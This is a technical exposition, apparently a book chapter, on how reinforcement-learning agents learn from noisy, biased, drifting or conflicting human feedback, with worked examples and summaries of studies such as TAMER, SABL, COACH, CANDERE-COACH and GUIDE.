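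Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, measured how often people make mistakes when giving feedback. Their trainers taught a virtual agent, usually drawn as a dog, to run towards a rat that appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen. Volunteers pressed the wrong key about 8.5 per cent of the time, and paid online workers in one study did so 3.4 per cent of the time. If each mistake reverses the signal, these rates reduce the average difference between feedback for right and wrong actions to 83 and 93 per cent of its error-free size. The right action was obvious in this task, so a harder one would probably produce more mistakes. One participant reported mixing up the buttons at first, and another blamed poor timing.

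### Mistakes that cluster

Mistakes do more harm when they cluster in states that are hard to see or judge. Suppose glare on the screen makes the trainer confuse left and right in cell 3 of the corridor. The trainer presses "bad" for 70 per cent of the steps right and "good" for 60 per cent of the steps left. The learned scores approach

- right: 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4
- left: 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2

The agent turns back one step before the goal, and further button presses make the model's scores more stable without correcting them. The model ranks a bad action above a good one whenever the trainer's error rates for the two actions add up to more than 1.

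An average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one cell. If one press in ten concerns cell 3 and the trainer errs 5 per cent of the time elsewhere, only about 11 per cent of all presses are wrong, yet this does more damage than random errors on 20 per cent of presses.

A model that generalises can also spread mistakes to states the trainer has never judged. Knox and Stone recommend such models for TAMER because no trainer can comment on every state. Suppose the model predicts a score by adding two weights, one for the action in any cell and one for the action in that particular cell. All weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.25. A mistaken "bad" for a step right in cell 3 lowers both weights by 0.25. The score of "right" falls to −0.5 in cell 3 and to −0.25 in cells 1 and 2. "Left" still scores 0, so the agent now steps left everywhere, and the trainer has to disapprove of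 "left" before the agent will try "right" again.

Generalisation also helps against random slips, which largely cancel because the shared weight averages presses from every cell. A consistent error in a frequently visited cell does not cancel.

### What silence means

TAMER skips steps without a signal, so it discards any information in the trainer's silence. The alternatives all involve guessing why the trainer gave no signal.

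If an agent treats silence as neutral feedback, each silent visit moves the model's score for an action towards 0. With a step size of 0.5, a score of +1 falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three silent visits, and a single mistaken "bad" would then push the action below one that the agent has never tried. The score also depends on how often the trainer responds. If a trainer praises a familiar good action 30 per cent of the time and a surprising but worse one 80 per cent of the time, their scores approach 0.3 and 0.8, so the worse action ranks higher.

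An agent that counts silence as positive feedback repeats whatever it did while the trainer wasn't looking, but counting silence as negative makes it abandon correct behaviour as soon as a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback.

The right reading depends on the trainer's habits. Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions into four strategies, based on whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The paid sessions in the table come from three studies and include only those in which the agent learned at least half of the task.

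| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually disapproval | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually disapproval | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers included people from dog-training groups, where trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. This probably explains why so many volunteers were reward-focused. The agent's appearance mattered less, as paid workers used much the same strategies whether it looked like a dog or a robot.

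To learn from silence, Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is then

- after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 stays silent after 14 per cent of correct actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent initially assigns equal probability to an action being right or wrong, one silence raises the probability that it is wrong to 86 per cent, and a second raises it to about 97 per cent. A balanced trainer, with μ₊ = μ₋, is equally likely to stay silent after correct and wrong actions, so silence carries no information and TAMER's rule of skipping silent steps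 is suitable.

Loftin and colleagues built this calculation into an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), which tracks the probability that each action is correct and chooses the most likely one. SABL must be given the trainer's strategy, and a wrong assumption can greatly impair learning. If it is set up for a punishment-focused trainer but has a reward-focused one, it counts the silence after each mistake as approval. A second version, I-SABL, estimates the strategy during training. Where presses have already made the correct action clear, it can use the trainer's silences to estimate whether silence tends to follow correct actions or wrong ones.

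In their first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL, set to assume a balanced trainer, with two learners that treated the presses as numbers and averaged them. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, the learner that ignored silence in 17 per cent, and the one that counted it as 0 in 19 per cent.

We can learn little about silence from this result, because SABL also ignored it in this setting and the two numerical learners did about equally well. SABL's advantage must come from how it used the presses. For example, it counted only the last press for each action, so a trainer could correct a mistake at once, whereas the other learners added up all the presses.

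The second study is a better test because it compared SABL with I-SABL. The two learned the first three quarters of the task at about the same speed, but I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to learn all of it. This fits how I-SABL works, since it can interpret silence only after presses have established some of the answers.

### Mostly positive signals

Trainers also tend to praise more than they disapprove. Knox and Stone (2014) gathered the evidence for this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen experiments, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performs worst. In Knox and Stone's own Tetris and Mountain Car experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than disapproval, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not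 clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than disapproval.

A TAMER agent can tolerate much of this distortion in feedback, because adding the same amount to the score of every action in a state does not change their ranking. The main danger involves actions the agent has not yet tried, which score 0. If a trainer praises a bad action 60 per cent of the time and disapproves otherwise, its score approaches +0.2, and the agent prefers it to every untried alternative.

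An agent that adds up future praise has a worse problem. Suppose the trainer's model gives +1 for each step right in the corridor and −0.5 for each step left. In cell 3, stepping into the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent could instead turn back and pace between cells 2 and 3 forever, which earns

(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Return from pacing | Return from finishing | Best choice |
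|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Finish |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 1 | Finish |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | Pace |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | Pace |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | Pace |

Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in praise, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely. The circling bicycle had the same problem, but here the trainer creates it even while disapproving of every step in the wrong direction. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal would have to be worth about 25 presses of "good" to break the loop, and with γ = 1 no finite amount of praise would be enough.

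Knox and Stone first tested this in 2012 with the models of 19 trainers from the Mountain Car experiment. They froze each model and used it as the reward for a SARSA agent at 15 discount factors. Each agent learned for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet every model predicted more praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five were moving in loops.

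The people in that experiment had trained short-sighted agents, so they might have given different feedback to agents that looked ahead. A second study therefore had people train agents with different discount factors. Paid online workers taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell grid where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Training ended after five visits to the goal or 300 steps.

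The robot used an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which treats Ĥ as the reward and recalculates the value of every cell about 40 times per step. It therefore acted almost optimally for the model's scores at the time, so poor planning cannot explain its failures. In this study, the model learned from every step and counted steps without feedback as 0.

After exclusions, 42 trainers remained across five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Compared with a discount factor of 0, the drop was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7. At every discount factor, trainers whose robots never reached the goal had given more praise relative to disapproval than those whose robots reached it.

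Some trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0 all trainers gave mostly praise, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly disapproval. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group said that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 final models (83 per cent) contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly disapproved. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives the share of models with a positive circuit as 66.7 per cent, but in Knox and Stone's other two accounts that figure is the share of trainers who gave mostly praise.

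### Letting the task continue

An agent earns more from a positive circuit than from reaching the goal because reaching the goal ends the praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty for reaching the goal by making the task continuing, so that the robot moved back to the start and went on collecting reward. In the corridor, an agent that walks to the goal and starts again earns +1 on every step, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, while pacing is worth about 25. Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task leaves the best policy unchanged, so general praise no longer matters either.

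Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers after exclusions. Success no longer fell as the discount factor γ rose from 0 to 0.99, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Only γ = 1, which makes little sense in a task that never ends, did noticeably worse. At discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful robots now received a higher proportion of praise, as one would expect.

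The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the goal five times and placed them in ten cells off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the goal from all ten. When a new obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found a way round it. One robot did so at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1, and none at lower settings. A short-sighted model stores which step to take in each cell, so it provides little guidance when that step becomes impossible.

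These gains depended on updating every cell of a small grid many times per step, which is impractical in a large task. In another study, Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly updated cells near the robot, as many common learning methods do. With the task still continuing and γ = 0.99, the median robot took 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for a robot that updated every cell. Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again responsible, because it raises the values of cells around the robot above 0 while distant cells keep their starting value of 0, so the robot tends to stay where it has already been.

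Making every signal negative, so that the agent hurries to finish, works only if every ending is a success. Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was, and an agent that receives only punishment would do best to jump into it. The robots that updated every cell in a continuing task again did best. For current applications, Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning, because large tasks usually force an agent to concentrate its updates nearby.

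### Repairing the labels

Random mistakes are the easiest fault to repair inside the model. One simple method, nearest-neighbour averaging, predicts an action's score by averaging the labels of the most similar cases. With five neighbours whose labels are each right 80 per cent of the time, the average has the right sign 94 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier.

Averaging over neighbouring examples corrects mistaken labels only if the neighbours share the same correct answer and their errors are independent. In Mountain Car, the correct push changes direction when the car starts to roll back, so averaging across that point blurs the distinction between the two directions. A credit window can also make errors dependent. If the agent copies one mistaken press to three successive steps, those steps may supply three of the five neighbours and outvote two correct labels.

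Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, try to find the wrong labels and reverse them. They start from Deep COACH, a method that uses each signal directly to make the agent's last action more or less likely. They add a classifier that predicts whether the trainer would approve of an action, and first train it on a few dozen labels known to be correct. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a batch of stored labels and measures how badly each one disagrees with the classifier's prediction.
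2. It keeps the labels that fit best. If 30 per cent of labels are wrong, it keeps the best 70 per cent.
3. It reverses a set share of the labels that fit worst.
4. It trains both the agent and the classifier on the result.

Li and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and finding a key to open a door. The trainer was a program that approved an action if it matched an expert's choice, then reversed a fixed share of its labels at random. When feedback was unlimited, ordinary Deep COACH learned to balance the pole even with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, as the 1 − 2ε calculation predicts, but its performance collapsed when feedback was limited.

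CANDERE-COACH learned all three tasks with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. On the spacecraft task, it was the only method tested to reach the standard score for a successful landing. At 40 per cent it still did best, but it fell short of that score and became unstable on the pole task. The same filter also helped a deep version of TAMER on the pole task, with better results at 30 per cent than at 40.

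The classifier had to keep learning as the agent reached new situations. In the pole task with 30 per cent noise, the share of correct labels among those the classifier kept rose to about 95 per cent when it went on learning, but fell over time when Li and colleagues froze it. The method also relied on a small set of clean labels. When that set was noisy, the method still worked well at 10 or 20 per cent noise but began to fail at 30 per cent.

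These noise levels are far above the 3.4 to 8.5 per cent that Loftin and colleagues measured. Even at 20 per cent, a version of Deep COACH that started with the same clean labels did nearly as well on the pole and door tasks. An elaborate filter may therefore add little when trainers make only occasional mistakes.

The filter is also unlikely to help with clustered mistakes. Li and colleagues assume that errors are random and that their rate is known. In the glare example, most labels in cell 3 are consistently wrong, so a classifier that keeps learning from them would eventually predict the wrong answer and reverse the few correct labels. The method also assumes one correct label for each action in each state. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent currently behaves, so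 a label that looks wrong may be a sincere judgement from an earlier stage of training.

A different repair adjusts the values of the labels and leaves all of them in place. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, cite CANDERE-COACH and apply such a correction to agents that operate desktop software. Their judge is a vision-language model that looks at the final screen and decides whether the agent has completed the task. Let e₊ be the probability that it rejects a success and e₋ the probability that it accepts a failure. For a judgement r of 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

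(r − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

On average, the corrected reward equals the true result. If both error rates are ε, the denominator is 1 − 2ε. Across three operating systems, the task completion rate was on average 5.1 percentage points higher for agents trained with the corrected reward than for agents trained with the raw judgements.

For signals of +1 and −1, the same reasoning gives a corrected signal of

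(h − e₋ + e₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

If both error rates are equal, the correction only stretches the scores and cannot change their order. It is more useful when the trainer praises too freely. In the earlier example, the trainer praised 60 per cent of bad actions, which gave them an average score of +0.2. If that trainer never disapproves of a good action, the correction turns +0.2 into (0.2 − 0.6)/0.4 = −1, and the agent moves on to an untried alternative.

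The correction needs both error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate them, using results they knew to be correct. Someone would have to check a sample of a live trainer's presses in the same way, and the resulting rates would hold only while the trainer kept judging by the same standard.

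## What happens when a trainer tires, changes standards or disagrees with another trainer?

Trainers seldom keep to one standard for a whole session, and two trainers may never have shared one. Either way, the agent fits a single model, Ĥ, to signals that come from more than one reinforcement function. If a share p of the signals for an action follow H₁ and the rest follow H₂, the learned score approaches

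pH₁(s, a) + (1 − p)H₂(s, a)

When p is the same for every action in a state, the model is a compromise, and an action that both functions rank highest still comes out on top. But p usually differs between actions. Suppose a trainer is lenient early in the session and strict later, and prefers action A to action B throughout:

| | Average signal for A | Average signal for B |
|---|---|---|
| Early, lenient | +1.0 | +0.5 |
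| Late, strict | +0.2 | −0.5 |

The agent takes B mostly at the start and A mostly at the end, so 90 per cent of B's signals come from the lenient period and 90 per cent of A's from the strict one. The learned scores are

- A: 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28
- B: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.40

The model now rates B higher, though the trainer never did. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Learning agents are prone to it because they take poor actions early and better ones later, while the trainer's standard is changing.

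### Why a tired trainer looks like a satisfied one

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) ran a learning agent called Cobot for five months in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine social actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people say they share a sentiment. Any user could reward or punish it. Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

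The average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that the agent was failing to learn. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that users' tastes drifted, because people in LambdaMOO value novelty and a popular feature can become an irritant. The other is that users stopped commenting once Cobot behaved as they wished. The best evidence for the second comes from two dedicated trainers, M and S. Cobot learned both trainers' strong preferences (its policy for M chose roll calls with probability 0.99), yet both gave feedback less often over time. That fits satisfaction, although they may simply have lost interest.

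The same problem arises with the Tetris trainers who had mostly stopped by the fifth game. Most of them said they could not get the agent to play any better, but Knox and Stone also report that trainers usually stopped once its performance was satisfactory. The record does not show whether a trainer stopped because they were satisfied or because they had given up.

The agent cannot easily tell a satisfied trainer from a tired one. Suppose it acts correctly 98 per cent of the time. A satisfied trainer responds to 5 per cent of correct actions and 80 per cent of mistakes, while a tired one responds to 5 per cent of all actions. Over 100 actions, the satisfied trainer responds about 6.5 times and the tired one 5 times. The difference comes from the two mistakes, so an agent that makes fewer mistakes gets less evidence of whether the trainer is still paying attention.

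Silence also means something different once a trainer is satisfied. The reward-focused trainer in the earlier example usually praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones. If the trainer stops praising what the agent has mastered, most silences follow correct actions. An agent that still assumes the old rate of praise would treat each silence as evidence of a mistake and could abandon good behaviour. TAMER avoids this by skipping steps without feedback, but its model then keeps whatever errors it had when the trainer went quiet.

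Tired trainers can also make more mistakes in the feedback they still give. Mistakes spread evenly over all actions would not change how the actions rank, but these fall mainly on situations that arise late in training, so the model is least accurate in the situations the agent has reached most recently.

### Displays that keep people training

An agent could test whether a quiet trainer is satisfied or tired by making deliberate mistakes. With the rates above, a satisfied trainer would miss three mistakes in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, and a tired one would miss them 86 per cent of the time. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which agents chose actions they rated as poor whenever recent feedback had been sparse. Their trainers gave feedback more often, but the agents performed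 worse.

Li, Hung and colleagues tried a less costly way to hold people's attention. They put a Tetris-playing TAMER agent on the internet and let volunteers train it as often as they liked for seven days. A control group saw the ordinary game. The other two groups also saw a bar chart above the board:

- The performance chart had a bar for each game, showing how many lines the agent had cleared.
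- The uncertainty chart had a bar for each piece, showing how far the current position was from the three most similar positions that had already received feedback.

They recruited 70 people and analysed the 51 who had trained a single agent under the correct identity. At the end, they tested each agent on 20 games without its trainer. The table shows the numbers of pieces watched and presses as multiples of the control group's average.

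| Chart | Trainers | Pieces watched | Presses | Lines cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 1 | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 645.1 |
| Performance | 16 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1,241.8 |

Both charts led trainers to give significantly more feedback. The group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents on average, but neither chart group's final score differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.24 and 0.27), so the ranking of the three groups may be due to chance. The experiment shows that giving several times as much feedback need not detectably improve the agent.

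The two charts also appear to have worked differently. People who saw the performance chart pressed a key only about 0.4 times as often per piece as the control group, but stayed much longer. Those who saw the uncertainty chart pressed about 1.3 times as often per piece as the control group. Li, Hung and colleagues suspect that they were pressing to bring the bar down, and cite the management maxim "you get what you measure". Consistent with this, the uncertainty group spread its feedback over a wider range of board shapes, including stacks piled high in the middle, where feedback was unlikely to help. Within that group, trainers whose feedback was more concentrated had better agents.

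If this explanation is right, the uncertainty chart changed the trainers' reinforcement function. Trainers in the control group pressed to mark a good placement, while those in the uncertainty group pressed partly to mark a position as dealt with. The agent learned from both kinds of press as if they were judgements of its play.

### Standards that rise as the agent improves

Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, explain the conjecture that trainers expect more as the agent improves. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall may at first reward it for walking towards the wall. Once the dog does that reliably, the trainer saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up. Knox and colleagues also suggest that standards can fall, because a bored trainer may accept more kinds of behaviour as good enough.

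They did not test the conjecture. They cite Cobot's falling feedback, which supports it only weakly because a user who says nothing about a familiar roll call has not necessarily come to dislike it.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which people judged the same action in the same state after seeing different earlier behaviour. Paid online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

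The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. In the first two episodes it acted as described, and in the third it always took the alright route. After every step, people moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The important rating is the one for the first step of the third episode:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
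| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue cannot explain a change of sign after two short episodes, so this is much better evidence of changing standards than tapering feedback is. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training, because the experimenters had labelled the dog's ability in advance, whereas a normal trainer has to infer it from watching.

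### Feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers' feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the agent's current policy, and V^π(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. In cell 2 of the corridor, right is worth 0.90 and left 0.73. Treating those values as fixed, the advantages depend on how often the agent already steps right:

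| Steps right in cell 2 | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +0.17 | 0 |
| Half the time | +0.085 | −0.085 |
| 90 per cent | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Always | 0 | −0.17 |

Praise for the right action fades as the agent adopts it, and disapproval of lapses grows sharper, as happened with the satisfied trainer. When there are three possible actions, a trainer may praise the second-best one if the agent usually does worse, but disapprove of it if the agent usually does better.

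The dog experiment supports this only in part. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people gave the alright dog that stayed alright a clearly negative average rating. The good dog that got worse should have received the harshest ratings if people were rating by advantage, but its average was no lower than the alright dog's. People may have been punishing a lack of progress, which would be yet another standard.

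TAMER handles fading praise badly because it treats each press as a sample of a fixed score. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large reward. They also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

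Suppose staying had a score of 5 and driving forward a score of 4. With a step size of 0.5, a single press of +1 lowers the score for staying to 3, below the score for driving forward. The trainer meant the press as "yes, carry on", but the update counted it as evidence that staying was worth only 1.

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on which Deep COACH is based, keeps no such scores. It changes the policy directly after each signal f:

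θ ← θ + αf∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

The parameters θ determine how likely each action is, and moving them along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes action a more likely. Even faint praise therefore strengthens the action, while silence leaves the parameters unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for frequent actions receiving more feedback. If the signals equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

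This rule also works with a trainer who praises too much. Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely and the effects cancel. They don't cancel if the trainer comments on some actions more often than on others.

COACH taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that required the trainer to build on earlier lessons, and it tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones. The only trainer was a co-author who deliberately reduced praise over time, so the demonstration shows what COACH can do with suitable feedback, but not how often ordinary trainers would succeed. COACH also doesn't learn a model of the trainer's feedback (Ĥ), so there is none to guide the agent after the trainer leaves or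 to turn into a potential for reward shaping.

### How quickly should the model forget?

An agent that keeps a trainer model can follow a changing standard by giving recent signals more weight. Knox, Fasel and Stone recommend learning methods that do this, including the incremental updates TAMER uses. For a single action, the update is a running average:

Ĥ ← Ĥ + α(h − Ĥ)

With a step size of α, a signal that arrived k signals ago has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ. If the trainer's standard moves steadily, the score is 1/α signals out of date by the time the next signal arrives. If the presses also vary at random, the score keeps a fraction α/(2 − α) of that random variance. With a step size of 0.1, the score is therefore ten signals out of date and keeps about 5 per cent of the noise variance.

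Suppose the average signal for an action falls by 0.02 with each press, and individual presses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8, roughly what a 20 per cent error rate produces. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors from the falling average and from the variation between presses.

| Step size α | Lag in signals | Noise variance kept | Error from lag | Error from noise | Typical total error |
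|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The best step size here is about 0.14, but to find it the designer would need to know how fast the trainer's standard drifts and how noisy the signals are. If the standard drifts by d per signal and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best step size is roughly (2d/σ)^(2/3). If the standard drifts eight times as fast, the best step size is about four times as large.

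The lag is counted in signals for that action, so when a trainer's standards drift, fatigue makes the score slower to reflect the change. With a lag of ten signals, the score is one minute out of date if the trainer comments on the action ten times a minute, but ten minutes out of date if the trainer tires and comments only once a minute.

A running average also doesn't update the score of an action that the agent has stopped taking. In the opening example, a large step size would bring A's score down to the strict +0.2, while B kept a score near +0.5 from the lenient period. The agent would return to B, receive some disapproval and go back to A. The trainer can correct B's score only if they are present when the agent returns to it.

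Some deep-learning agents store every signal and train on all of them repeatedly. If they sample the whole session equally, they are in effect using a plain average, which lags by half the session when feedback drifts steadily. After 1,000 signals, the lag is about 500 signals.

### Comparing ratings only with their neighbours

For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) collected the data for an unusually large test of inconsistent feedback. Fifty people with no training in the task or the algorithm guided agents in three video games: Bowling, Find Treasure (searching a maze) and Hide-and-Seek (catching an opponent in a maze). They rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a window, so it received a number at every step instead of occasional presses.

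GUIDE adds the trainer's rating directly to the environment reward, after shifting it back by a fixed delay of two seconds in Bowling and one second in the maze games. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves. Meanwhile, a neural network learns by ordinary regression to predict the ratings, and it replaces the trainer after ten minutes. In the maze games, the guided agents succeeded up to 30 percentage points more often than the same learning algorithm without a trainer.

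The trainers differed considerably. Zhang and colleagues gave each person six short cognitive tests, and the 15 highest scorers produced better agents than the group as a whole. Trainers with quicker reflexes tended to get better results in Hide-and-Seek, probably because their ratings were matched to the right moment. Using a single delay for all fifty people would have that effect, since the same delay suits some trainers better than others.

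Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused these ratings to build a better replacement for the absent trainer. They looked for pairs of nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart and found that the same person had often rated the two very differently. They interpret this as a shift in expectations, with people rewarding exploration early on and demanding progress towards the goal later. Lapses of attention could also produce this pattern, as could context missing from a three-frame clip, such as whether the agent had already searched that part of the maze.

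Their method assumes that a person's standard is nearly constant for five seconds. It works as follows:

1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair, mark the clip with the higher rating as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, mark the pair as a tie.
3. Move the window along and repeat.
4. Fit a reward model r that predicts the preferences.

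The model gives the probability that clip A is preferable to clip B as

P(A ≻ B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This helps when a rating is H plus an offset b that drifts slowly with the trainer's mood, because subtracting one rating from another leaves the difference in H plus the change in b between the two moments. If b falls by 1 over ten minutes, it changes by less than 0.01 within a window, far below the tie margin of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the opening example, A beats B whenever both fall in the same window, whether early or late, so the reversal disappears.

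The drawback is that the method discards all direct comparisons between distant moments. If A and B never occur within five seconds of each other, the model can rank them only through other clips that link them. The subtraction also doesn't remove the effect of a change in the trainer's aim. A trainer who first prefers exploring to approaching the treasure and later prefers the opposite will supply contradictory pairs.

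With the 15 highest-scoring trainers, agents that continued learning from this model did better than GUIDE's in all three games. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the window and compared ratings from the whole session. This drop is better evidence of drift than the matched clips, because random errors would spoil nearby and distant comparisons equally. With all 50 trainers, however, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing neighbouring ratings cannot help when the ratings within a window are unreliable.

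### When one trainer presses more than the others

The simplest way to learn from several people is to pool their signals and fit one model. This gives each press one vote, so people who press more count for more. Suppose one trainer praises an action ten times, while two others each disapprove of it twice. The pooled average is

(10 − 4) / 14 = +0.43

Two of the three trainers dislike the action, but the model gives it a positive score. If the agent averages each person's signals before combining them, the score is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. Adding up rapid presses distorts the pooled score even when everyone comments equally often, because one trainer who taps "good" five times in quick succession outweighs four who each tap "bad" once.

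In LambdaMOO, user M supplied 594 of Cobot's 3,171 rewards and punishments, almost 19 per cent, while the other 253 users supplied about ten each on average. If the designers had pooled all the feedback, M's liking for roll calls would have counted as much as the opinions of nearly 60 average users.

Isbell and colleagues had expected this and gave Cobot a separate model for each user. Cobot chose each action from a mixture of the policies for the users who were present. It shifted strongly towards roll calls when M was in the room and returned to a more even mix of actions when M left. Using separate models left little data for most users. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 or fewer signals, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random.

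Whether to pool or separate therefore depends on how much feedback there is. Suppose two trainers' true scores for an action differ by D, and each gives n signals with a standard deviation of σ. Separate models have an average squared error of σ²/n. A pooled model halves the error from noise but misses each trainer's score by D/2, so its squared error is σ²/(2n) + D²/4. Pooling is more accurate when

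D < σ√(2/n)

With σ = 0.8 and five signals from each trainer, pooling the signals works better unless the trainers differ by more than about 0.5. With 50 signals each, that threshold falls to 0.16.

As a compromise, Ji and Chen fitted a separate model for each of the 50 trainers, then used every model to compare pairs of clips from the other trainers' sessions. The average of the 50 votes became the pair's new label, so a narrow majority gave a label near 0.5 and a large majority gave one near 0 or 1. A final model learned from these labels. Each trainer had one vote, however extreme their ratings were, and everybody's data contributed.

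Voting outperformed the other methods tested on the maze games, and even beat rewards that experts had designed by hand. Pooling all the ratings into one model did well in Bowling but worse than voting in the mazes. Replacing the average vote with a plain majority made the agents perform worse, since a majority vote discards the difference between a narrow margin and a wide one.

Voting worked about as well with all 50 trainers as with the top 15. The 15 lowest scorers, 30 per cent of the group, cast between 29 and 30 per cent of the winning votes in each game, so they voted with the majority almost as often as anyone else. Their poorer individual results apparently came from errors that differed from person to person, which voting removes.

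### Estimating who is reliable

Giving every trainer an equal vote wastes information if some trainers are much more accurate than others. Suppose each trainer's "good" or "bad" is independently right with a known probability c. The best way to combine their feedback is to weight each trainer by log(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.2 for a trainer who is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60 per cent of the time. One trainer of the first kind therefore outweighs five of the second kind who all disagree with them. A trainer who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the agent treats their "bad" as evidence that the action was good.

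The agent does not know c, but it can estimate it from how often trainers agree. Suppose three trainers judge the same actions, make independent errors and are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- 90 and 80: 0.72 + 0.02 = 74 per cent
- 90 and 60: 0.54 + 0.04 = 58 per cent
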